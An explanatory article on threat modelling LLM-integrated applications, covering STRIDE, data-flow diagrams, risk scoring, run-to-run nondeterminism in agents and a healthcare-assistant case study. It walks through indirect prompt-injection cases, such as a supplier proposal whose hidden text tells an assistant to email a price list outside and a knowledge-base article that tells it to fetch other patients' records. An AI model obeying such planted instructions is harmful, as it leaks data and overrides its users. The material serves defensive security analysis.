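# Threat modelling for applications built on large language models, and its limits when behaviour varies between runs

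## Threat modelling and LLM-integrated applications

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for ways someone could attack or misuse it, and deciding what to do about each one. A threat here is an action that can cause harm. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, gives the example of a program interface that lets anyone connect and run commands without logging in. Teams prefer to do this work early, because changing a diagram takes far less work than changing code that other programs already depend on. The result is a threat model, a record of what the system contains, what could go wrong with it and what the team is doing about each threat.

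Engineers developed threat modelling for ordinary software such as operating systems and web applications. They now also apply it to software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in response to the text it receives. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, call such software an LLM-integrated application, in which the model is one component among others and reads data or calls tools. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, notes that stolen credentials and other well-known threats still apply to the rest of the system.

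### The four questions

Much current threat modelling practice follows four questions from Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. He refined their wording between 2006 and 2014 and sets them out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). The first two are "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The other two are what the team will do about each problem and whether it did a good job.

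A team answers the first question by agreeing on a scope and drawing a picture of it. Shostack deliberately chose "working on" over "building" because teams that ask what they are building tend to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that nobody wants to reopen. Asking what they are working on focuses them on the parts they can still change easily. He kept the second question equally plain so that people who have never learned a security checklist can answer it without debating the definition of "threat".

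A team can answer the third question in four ways for each threat. It can mitigate the risk by adding a safeguard, eliminate it by removing the feature that creates it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Shostack's example of elimination is a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never uses them again. The easiest way for it to protect the pictures is to stop collecting them.

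The last question began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed the bugs. Shostack later widened it to include whether the work was worth the effort, and whether penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions against itself) and incident reports reveal fewer problems over time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, instead uses the phrase "a good enough job", which is easier on beginners but doesn't define how much is enough.

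### Drawing a small staff assistant

Threat modellers usually draw a system as a data-flow diagram, which software engineers have used since the 1970s. Styles vary, but Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that all share four elements. An external entity is a person or outside system that exchanges data with the software. A process is running code that receives data and acts on it. A data store, such as a database or folder, holds data, and a data flow is an arrow showing data moving between the other elements. In the early 2000s security engineers added the trust boundary, a line marking where data or requests pass between parts with different levels of trust or privilege. The standard example is the line between a customer's browser and a company's server. The company cannot control what the browser sends, so code on the server has to check it.

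Suppose a company builds a small assistant for its staff that can search internal files and send email. An employee types "Find the cleaning contract and email Priya the renewal date" into the chat window. The application's code assembles a single text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as to answer only from company files. The user input follows, and perhaps memory, which is notes the application saved from earlier conversations.

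The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Some of the text it returns is a tool call, a request that the surrounding software run a function. Here the first tool call is a search for "cleaning contract". The code runs the search, adds the retrieved documents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which returns a second tool call containing Priya's address and a short message. The code then sends the email. When the model returns a reply for the employee, the output handling code checks and formats it before the chat window displays it. An agent is an application in which the model repeatedly chooses the next tool call based on the results so far. A run is one execution, from the request to the final output or action.

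An analyst can draw this application with the ordinary symbols. The employee and the people who receive email are external entities. The application code, the model, the search function and the email function are processes. The file collection, the memory and the activity log are data stores. One trust boundary separates the employee's browser from the server, and another separates the company's mail system from the internet. If the company rents the model from an outside provider, a third separates the server from that provider.

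The search function may run with the employee's own access rights or with those of a service account that can read every file in the company. This choice is easy to overlook because the drawing has the same boxes and arrows either way, so the analyst has to write the rights down. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends documenting tool permissions along with the flows and boundaries, and marking every point where a person must approve an action. Here, the employee might have to click to approve an email before the assistant sends it.

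### STRIDE and the ranking of threats

After drawing the diagram, the analyst needs a way to search it for threats. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each of its six letters stands for a type of threat that violates a property a secure system should have.

| Threat | What happens | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or system | Authenticity |
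| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and no record can settle the matter | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Data reach someone who has no right to them | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights that nobody granted them | Authorisation |

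The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time and asks which of the six threats could occur there. A stranger could log in under the employee's name (spoofing), or the employee could send an email through the assistant and later deny it, because the log records only that "the assistant" sent it (repudiation). Someone could read or alter her request between her browser and the server unless the connection is encrypted. For the file collection, the analyst asks who can write to the shared folders as well as who can read them. If the search function runs under the service account, an employee could reach the salary files by asking for them (elevation of privilege). A few people could use up the model's monthly budget by submitting enormous documents (denial of service).

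The team records each finding in a fixed form. AWS uses a sentence pattern that names the source of the threat, its prerequisites, the action, the consequence and the affected asset. For the salary files, the entry might read "An employee with access to the chat window can request documents she has no right to see, which leads to disclosure of salaries and harms the confidentiality of personnel data." The team lists its safeguards beside the entry, ideally at least one that prevents the event and one that detects it. Here, running the search with the employee's own access rights is preventive, and an alert on unusual searches is detective.

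Teams cannot fix every threat at once, so they rank them, conventionally by multiplying likelihood by impact. Suppose a team scores both from 1 to 5. An employee leaving a session open on a shared computer scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for a product of 8. Theft of the whole file collection scores 1 and 5, for a product of 5, so the open session comes first. The method is crude, and it depends on a sensible estimate of likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* now advises against the multiplication for systems that operate at massive scale.

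### Prompt injection

The threats found in the diagram so far would be familiar to an analyst of ordinary software. The main threat that LLMs add is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, traces the name to SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as part of a database command.

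In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the application. Shostack imagines an expenses system in which a claimant adds a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve out-of-policy claims than to flag them. If an LLM makes the decision and nothing else checks it, he expects the out-of-policy hotel bill to be approved. In the staff assistant, the direct attacker is an employee who has already logged in, and what she gains depends on the tools' permissions. If the search runs with her own rights, a successful injection returns only files she could have opened anyway. If it runs under the service account, the injection may expose salaries, and the excessive permission is then at least as much to blame as the injection.

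Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Shostack has put a harmless example on his own website, a comment that asks any LLM summarising the page to praise his training courses. A harmful one could reach the staff assistant through a supplier's proposal. The supplier adds an instruction in tiny print for any assistant summarising the document to also email the current price list to a certain address. Somebody saves the proposal in a shared folder. Weeks later an employee asks for a summary of all the proposals, the search function includes this one in its results, and the code adds it to the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it returns a tool call for the email and the software sends the message. The supplier never logged in, and the email function received a properly formed request from the component that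 normally makes them.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the database command first and passing the user's text separately, as a value, so that the database never interprets it as a command. An LLM has no separate channel for data. The system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's proposal all reach it in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text, and its output depends on the whole sequence. Developers can mark where each part starts and train a model to give the system prompt more weight. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but neither rules it out. Shostack therefore calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", which is compatible with the claim by Jedrzejewski and colleagues that instructions added as guardrails during a model's later training help to mitigate it.

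Security engineers call a safeguard of that sort a probabilistic control because it works only with some probability. A classifier that looks for suspicious text is another example. A deterministic control is ordinary code that gives the same decision for the same request and state. If the email function refuses every address outside the company, the assistant cannot use it to send the price list to an outside address, however persuasive the tiny print is. The staff also can't write to customers through the assistant, and that restriction may or may not be acceptable.

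Prompt injection would still be possible if a model always returned the same output for the same prompt, because the model would still have no firm line between instructions and data. The supplier's attack would then work either every time or never.

Analysts look for further threats of this kind in public catalogues. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the open security community OWASP (2026), ranks the most critical risks, and its August 2026 edition draws on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, where an application can do more than its task requires. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, is a larger knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. Cunningham and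 Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it now has monthly releases and wider coverage of agents. In August 2026 it had 16 tactics and 101 top-level techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*

### The assumption of predictable behaviour

A longer catalogue helps with threats that nobody had thought of, but several authors believe that LLMs also break assumptions behind existing threat modelling methods. Microsoft states that traditional threat modelling grew up around deterministic software, with known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs and fairly stable ways of failing, and that generative AI breaks many of these assumptions. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also describe existing methods as tailored to deterministic software. LLM-integrated applications are typically non-deterministic. They can behave differently in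 two runs that receive the same visible request, either because the model picks its words partly at random or because something the user can't see has changed. Microsoft concludes that analysts have to reason about a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, rather than one expected path.

Neither source tests the claim. Microsoft's is guidance for practitioners. Jedrzejewski and colleagues present a research plan and call for researchers to evaluate how well conventional methods work. In their one early trial, they asked ChatGPT to write a threat model for a simple application, but they did not examine where those methods fail.

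Others think existing methods need less change. Shostack maintains that data-flow diagrams do not even need new symbols for LLMs, though he concedes that STRIDE may miss some of their threats and that the best available defences are probabilistic. His colleague Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, accepts that nobody can model an LLM as they would a traditional database, but holds that the four questions still organise the work. Both work for a firm that sells threat modelling courses, so their confidence in the method is unsurprising. But AWS also applies the four questions, the diagrams and STRIDE to generative AI with little alteration, while acknowledging that the outputs are non-deterministic.

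Microsoft writes that traditional threat modelling assumes "that risks can be 100% mitigated". This description is open to dispute, because Shostack's third question allows a team to accept or transfer a risk, and such a team does not assume that it can remove every one. Traditional diagrams have also always included people, who are unpredictable and may click on the wrong link on some days but not others.

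The claim that "threat models assume predictable behaviour" could mean several things, some of which may be true and others false. It could mean that the diagram omits data flows that arise only when the model chooses a tool, or that the checklist has no category for what goes wrong. It could also mean that an analyst has no basis for a likelihood score when the same attack succeeds in one run and fails in another, or that a safeguard can pass its test and then fail in the next run.

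## Why the same request can produce different actions

Developers can use a setting called temperature to control how random an LLM's output is. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025.

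The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model that anyone can download, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, which came in a passage about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so answers that differ by one word can differ more as they continue.

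If two runs of the same request differ only in how they name a person's birthplace, the difference is harmless. In an agent, however, the first token that differs could be the start of a tool's name or an email address, so the agent could call a different tool or email a different person.

### Rounding and server load

The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

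A server handles several users' requests together to save time, and its software divides up the arithmetic differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores on a busy server and a quiet one. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference is enough to change which ranks first. Many engineers had attributed the variation to graphics processors, which do many additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation incomplete, because when it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

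According to the lab, the server as a whole is still deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would always give the same outputs. An individual user sees variation because her output also depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which she cannot know. The text of those requests does not affect her answer.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the fix makes the model slower. In a separate test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, and the deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved one component. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on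 an open-source program for running LLMs, reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version. A company that runs its own model can choose to accept slower answers, but one that rents a model depends on whether the provider offers the deterministic version.

### How sampling chooses a tool

Many applications run above temperature zero, where the software deliberately samples from the possible next tokens. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

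$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *p_i* is the probability of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between scores and so favours the leading token. Zero itself cannot go into the formula, because it would mean dividing by zero. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, software usually treats it as an instruction to take the highest score.

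Suppose the staff assistant has found the cleaning contract, and the model can now either send the email or search again. For simplicity, suppose also that each option is a single token and that the score for sending is 3 higher than the score for searching. The probability of a second search at temperature *T* is then 1/(1 + exp(3/*T*)), which is 4.7% at *T* = 1 and 0.25% at *T* = 0.5. Even at *T* = 0.5, an office that sends 2,000 such requests a week would see about five second searches a week.

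Small probabilities also add up over a long run. If the agent makes ten independent choices of this kind at *T* = 1, it takes the more likely option every time with probability 0.953¹⁰, or about 62%. In the other 38% of runs, it takes the less likely option at least once. At *T* = 0.5, this happens in only about 2.4% of runs. Real choices aren't independent, because an unexpected search adds new documents to the prompt and changes the scores for everything after it. A less likely choice isn't necessarily a mistake either. A second search may waste a few seconds, or it may find the right contract.

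Raising the temperature makes unlikely actions more likely. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer asks for a refund and the agent has four possible next steps, one of which is to deny the request outright. The scores for the four steps stay the same, but the probability of denial rises from 0.1% at *T* = 0.5 to 1.9% at *T* = 1 and 7.9% at *T* = 2.

Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95% and *T* = 1, sending the email is the only option kept, because its probability is 95.3%, and the second search can no longer happen. But if a slightly different prompt narrows the gap in scores from 3 to 2.9, the probability of sending falls to 94.8%, and searching becomes possible again, with a probability of 5.2%. A cut-off like this cannot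 replace a permission check, because it depends on the scores and not on what the action would do.

The random draws are repeatable in principle. Software takes them from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, prompt, model and numerical conditions, the software selects the same tokens. SGLang lets developers set a seed for each request, so they can repeat a run even above temperature zero.

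### Inputs that the user cannot see

A fixed seed only helps if the model receives the same prompt, and in the staff assistant the employee's request is a small part of the prompt. Suppose she asks for the renewal date in the same words on Monday and Thursday. The prompt could still be different on Thursday. A colleague may have saved a revised contract in the shared folder on Wednesday, so the search returns that one instead. The application may have saved a note in its memory that Priya has changed department. Or the search may time out, and the code tells the model to continue without the results.

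Hydari and Iqbal separate these causes by where they enter the system, and each needs its own remedy. To repeat a run, a developer has to restore the memory and retrieved documents as they were and replay recorded tool results instead of calling live tools, because a fixed seed does not stop a web page or database row from changing. The timing of retries and fallbacks may matter too.

The model can also change. If a provider updates the version behind a service, the same prompt may produce different output probabilities. Sampling varies the results between runs without changing those probabilities. If a team ran the same test a hundred times before the update, it would have a good estimate of the old version's behaviour, but that estimate may not hold for the new one.

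These causes look alike to the employee, but the analyst has to investigate them differently. For sampling, she can hold everything else fixed, run the request many times and estimate how often each action occurs. The seed is also an unseen input, but nobody chose it, and the formula gives the probabilities. An attacker normally can't choose the random draw, though he can try again. A retrieved document is different because somebody wrote it, and a supplier who can get a proposal into the shared folder can choose part of the prompt. Repeating the test on a frozen copy of the folder would never reveal this, so the analyst also has to ask who can write there.

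Rewording a request can also change the action, even in a completely deterministic application. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing but may consistently lead to different actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately from variation between identical runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of each task. The models differed substantially in how much the paraphrases hurt their success rates, although most coped well when tools failed or returned data in a different format. Repeating a test with one phrasing therefore doesn't show how an application will respond to other phrasings.

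### How often agents take a different path

Several researchers have counted how often agents act differently when the request stays the same. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 factual questions that each required information from more than one passage. The agents had three tools, for searching, retrieving a text and submitting an answer. The collection of texts was fixed, so changes in the documents could not have caused the differences. Mehta ran each question ten times at temperature 0.7 and counted the distinct sequences of actions, then ran 20 of the questions five times each at several temperatures. The table gives the average number of distinct sequences per question.

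| Model | 10 runs at 0.7, 200 questions | 5 runs at 0.7, 20 questions | 5 runs at 0, same 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Setting the temperature to zero made Claude and Gemini follow a single path on every question in this small sample, but GPT-5 and Llama still varied. The setting may also not work as a developer expects. At 0.7, Gemini at first repeated the same sequence in over 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set a top-p threshold.

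Agents tended to produce more distinct sequences on questions where they took more steps. This is consistent with the ten-choice calculation, although hard questions may cause both the extra steps and the variation. Mehta also found that accuracy was lower where behaviour varied more. It was 82–87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41–65% on those with four or more, though he attributes much of the gap to difficulty. On 5.5–10% of questions, an agent stuck to one or two sequences and its most common answer was wrong, so an agent that behaves the same way in every test may be repeating a mistake.

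Counting distinct sequences is a crude measure. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes an alternative, points out that exact matching treats two runs as different even if one has just a single extra action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave partial credit to runs that partly matched. He tested six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 19 office tasks such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature 1, the default for most providers, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input.

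To compare two runs, he counted how many tool names he would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. He divided this by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from one to get the similarity. If one run searches and then emails, and another searches, looks up a contact and then emails, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87 over all tasks and models, and the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences per task. Similarity was lower for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the rest.

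The arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms, dates and recipients, varied more. Yagubyan measured their consistency by dividing the number of values that two calls share by the number of different values across both, and the average was 0.69. He found no significant relation between this score and success at the task, and concluded that variation in arguments is benign. That is not a safe assumption in a threat model, although it may be true of the search terms and message wording in his tasks. Two emails that each have a recipient, a subject and a body score 2/4 whether they differ only in the wording of the body or only in the recipient, but a different recipient may mean that the renewal date has gone to a stranger.

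Sixty per cent of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing the first two tool calls of a live run with those of a reference run and flagging any differences. This check needs few resources and may catch many ordinary failures. It would miss the other 40%, as well as any email sent to the wrong person after two normal searches.

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one requiring web browsing and file handling, and ran each task five times at temperature zero. The agents chose similar types of action across runs but varied more in the order in which they took them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of measures and tests, makes the same distinction. An agent handling a refund request varies in its types of action if it sometimes completes all the steps and sometimes only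 refunds the customer, but it varies only in sequence if it completes the same steps in a different order. The order can matter just as much for security, because an identity check is of little use after the refund has been made.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any remaining variation would come from causes other than sampling, such as rounding and server load. Providers offer no temperature setting for the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those models ran on the default settings, so some of the variation in their results may still come from sampling.

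### What designers leave to the model

The measurements cover agents that pick each tool call as they go, but many applications give the model less freedom than this, and some give it more. A non-deterministic design pattern is a way of building an application that leaves the content, the order of steps or the choice of tools to the model at run time. The table lists the common patterns in order of how much freedom they give the model, starting with the least.

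| What the model decides | Example | What the designer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The text within a fixed workflow | Code finds the contract, the model summarises it and code displays the summary | Every component, every data flow and the order of the steps |
| The branch taken | The model labels a request "answer", "refuse" or "pass to a person", and code follows the label | Every branch, but not which one a request will take |
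| The next tool call | The staff assistant searches, reads the results and then searches again or sends an email | The tools, their permissions and any limit on the number of calls |
| The whole plan | The model writes a list of steps, and code carries them out | The tools and their permissions, plus the steps themselves once the model has written them |
| The tools or other agents involved | The model finds a translation service in an online catalogue and sends it the contract | The application's own access rights and the rules for connecting to something new |

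The choice between a fixed workflow and an agent is separate from the choice of temperature. An analyst can diagram every step of a fixed workflow, even if a high temperature means the wording of its summary may vary between runs. An agent at temperature zero may behave identically each time a test request is repeated, then take a path nobody has seen when it receives a new request.

In a fixed workflow, the analyst knows where the model's text will go but can't predict what it will contain. The text can still do damage, for example if the summary gives the wrong renewal date or includes somebody's salary. Branches add a little work, because she has to examine each one as if every request might take it and check that the code responds safely when the model returns a label that isn't on the list.

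When the model chooses each tool call, there are too many possible paths to list. The staff assistant has only two tools, but with a limit of ten calls there are 2,046 possible sequences. Yagubyan's ten tools allow about 11 billion sequences of up to ten calls, not counting differences in the arguments. His ten runs per task covered only a few of these and could easily have missed others that do occur, since a path that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in ten. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that software testers have no widely accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests should cover. For ordinary code, they can at least measure the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed.

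The analyst can still work from the agent's permissions. Because the staff assistant can send email, any file its search function can open could end up in a message. She can draw that flow on the diagram even if no developer intended it and no test run has produced it. She then knows the outer limit of what the agent could do with its tools, but not how likely it is to do any of it.

A written plan lets code or a person check the steps before the first one happens. An employee might see a plan to search for the contract and then email Priya, and approve both steps. If the model can revise the plan after reading the contract, the employee's approval covers only the original version. The plan also has to include each step's arguments, because "send an email" looks the same whoever receives it.

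When the model can bring in new tools or agents during a run, the diagram may lack a component that the next run will use. In the translation example, the contract crosses a trust boundary to a company the analyst has never heard of, so she could not have asked beforehand what it does with customers' files. She can still examine the rules for new connections and the data the assistant could pass on. If the developer limits the assistant to a list of approved services, she can add each one to the diagram and check it, but the assistant can no longer use any others.

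## STRIDE applied to a healthcare assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies the conventional method to a larger application than the staff assistant, one that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. Nagaraja and Bahsi, security researchers at Northern Arizona University, drew a data-flow diagram of the system and used STRIDE to identify threats to it. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) had earlier taken a similar approach to an application called LLM-Doctor. Nagaraja and Bahsi objected that Tete did not link the threats to particular components, so developers could not tell which part to fix.

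### The assistant and its trust boundaries

The assistant's design is based on openCHA, an open-source framework for building conversational health agents. Suppose a patient asks in Spanish whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The web application passes her question to the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the other components. Within the orchestrator, the Task Executor uses an outside service to translate the question into English and passes the translation to the Task Planner, which uses the model to work out the necessary steps. The Task Executor then fetches the patient's records from the healthcare platform and looks up the two drugs in an outside medical knowledge base. A data store called the Data Pipeline holds the intermediate results. Finally, the Task Planner sends the material to the model, and the two exchange messages until they produce a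 satisfactory answer.

The full diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw the model as a process because they assume that the operator downloads a ready-made model and runs it on its own servers without further training. If the operator rented the model from a provider, they would draw it as an external entity.

This matters because they use a version of STRIDE in which the threats to check depend on the type of element. The analyst checks a process for all six threats, but an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation. A data flow is checked for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and a data store for those three plus repudiation. With a rented model, the analyst would not check the model itself for tampering, and would have to find prompt injection by examining the data flows into it.

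The diagram has eight trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What is inside | Trust assumption |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and doctors | The web application does not trust their input |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and the patient database | They trust each other |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base and analysis models | Untrusted |
| Orchestrator | Task Executor, Task Planner and Data Pipeline | They trust each other |
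| LLM interaction | The model | Data going in or out is untrusted |
| External communication | The outside repository that supplies model updates | Untrusted |
| Model management | The update process and the store of model versions | They trust each other |
| Logging and metrics | The monitoring process and its logs | They trust each other |

Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect. They generally leave components inside a boundary out of the direct analysis, except for the Data Pipeline.

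### The threats in the model, the data store and the orchestrator

To save space, they published the STRIDE analysis of only four of the 49 elements: the user, the flow from the user to the web application, the model and the Data Pipeline. The table gives the main threats for the last two.

| Threat | The model | The Data Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker supplies a fake model update or poses as the Task Planner | Does not apply to data stores |
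| Tampering | Direct or indirect prompt injection leads to unsafe medical advice | An attacker alters or inserts patient metadata |
| Repudiation | An attacker changes the logs to hide a malicious prompt | An attacker deletes the record of a false entry |
| Information disclosure | Crafted prompts extract patient data, or a script in the model's output steals data from the patient's web page | Weak encryption or stolen credentials expose patient data |
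| Denial of service | Floods of queries, or a few very demanding ones, overload the model | Floods or complex queries delay access to data |
| Elevation of privilege | Weak access controls let an attacker change the model's parameters | Does not apply to data stores |

The paper has no such analysis for the orchestrator's two processes, but some of their threats appear elsewhere. An attacker could impersonate the Task Planner, because the model cannot check who is sending it prompts unless the two authenticate each other. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a follow-up on the same assistant, describes an attacker who adds a task, skips an allergy check or plants false data in shared memory, all of which would count as tampering. An analyst completing the exercise would also ask about elevation of privilege, in particular whether the Task Executor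 can fetch records that the current user has no right to see.

The 2025 paper sorts threats into three classes. Conventional threats, such as intercepted traffic and stolen passwords, target the infrastructure. Adversarial threats target the machine learning model, for example by copying it through repeated queries or extracting its training data. Conversational threats manipulate what the model reads, and prompt injection is the main example. Nagaraja and Bahsi separate this class from the adversarial one because the attacker works through ordinary language. However, the classes overlap. Nagaraja and Bahsi list overloading the model as an adversarial threat and overloading it with demanding prompts as a conversational one. An attacker may also need a conventional attack, such as hijacking a doctor's account, before they can send a malicious prompt.

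The classes are still useful for dividing the work. Prompt injection appears in the analysis twice, at the flow from the user and at the model. Security engineers could filter the incoming text, while data scientists could train the model to reject malicious instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these teams often work separately. Both controls are probabilistic, so even a well-coordinated hospital would need another way to limit the damage when they fail.

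All three classes assume an attacker. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude overreliance on the model's answers because they are not studying hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and they assume that its outputs are trustworthy. Their threat model would therefore omit a wrong dose that the model produces without outside influence, although it could harm the patient as badly as one caused by an attacker.

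### From an attacker's goal to a risk score

A list of threats for each component is hard to rank. To judge how likely someone is to tamper with the Data Pipeline, the analyst has to know how they would reach it and what they would want. In the follow-up, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore start from three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records or making the system unavailable. They build an attack tree for each goal and publish the details of the first.

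An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that lead there. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node. Closing one branch therefore blocks an AND node, while an OR node stays open as long as any other branch works.

The tree for interfering with medical procedures has five branches under an OR node. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood of each from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain).

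| Branch | What the attacker needs first | What he then does | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A hijacked account, an infected device, a malicious user, a leaked access key or intercepted traffic | Gives the model instructions directly, or hides them in content from a translator, knowledge base or tool | 4 |
| Session mismanagement | Stolen session credentials, intercepted traffic or insider access | Takes over a session or changes what the assistant remembers | 3–4 |
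| Orchestration errors | Missing workflow checks, weak authentication or unchecked reuse of shared memory | Adds or reorders tasks, plants false data or poses as a trusted agent | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | Access to the model's files, outputs or training process | Poisons, replaces or extracts the model | 2–3 |
| Intercepted web session | Control over the network connection | Changes questions in transit | 3 |

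The alternatives in the second column for prompt injection are also OR conditions. Poisoning the model, one form of model tampering, is an AND node because the attacker needs all three of access to the training data, a model that the operator is still retraining, and weak checks on the data. In the 2025 design, the operator never retrains the model, so this path is closed. The follow-up drops that assumption because healthcare providers adapt models in practice.

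Nagaraja and Bahsi then derive four risks from the tree. They rate the impact of each risk from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system) and multiply that rating by the risk's likelihood.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
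| Information from one patient affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

They base the likelihood on the most plausible attack path rather than an average over all paths, because an attacker needs only one. For a misdiagnosis, the easiest path is direct prompt injection, which requires no medical knowledge or special access. Even if the hospital blocked injection completely, an attacker could still intercept a web session, which has a likelihood of 3, so the score would fall no lower than 15.

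An unauthorised procedure usually requires an attacker to inject a prompt (likelihood 4) and the orchestrator to carry out the resulting instruction without a proper check (likelihood 2–3). Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the combined likelihood as 3.

These ratings are the researchers' judgement. The system is only a design, although the 2025 paper refers to deploying a model "into our system". Neither study reports running or attacking the assistant, and Nagaraja and Bahsi leave validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work.

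### Mutual trust after the model has read hostile text

The method finds many ordinary security faults even without a working system. The team learns that it should encrypt the connection to the web application, protect the logs from alteration and make the Task Planner prove its identity to the model. It also gets a list of places where untrusted text enters the system, including the user's questions, the translator's output and the knowledge base. None of these findings depends on the model behaving the same way each time.

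The method is weaker once the text has crossed a boundary. In the follow-up, Nagaraja and Bahsi "assumed secure" any flow within a boundary "due to mutual trust". Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a knowledge base article, telling any assistant that reads it to fetch the records of other patients with the same condition. The Task Executor retrieves the article across a boundary, so the analyst examines that flow. When the Task Executor then passes the article to the Task Planner, the analyst treats the flow as secure because both components are inside the orchestrator.

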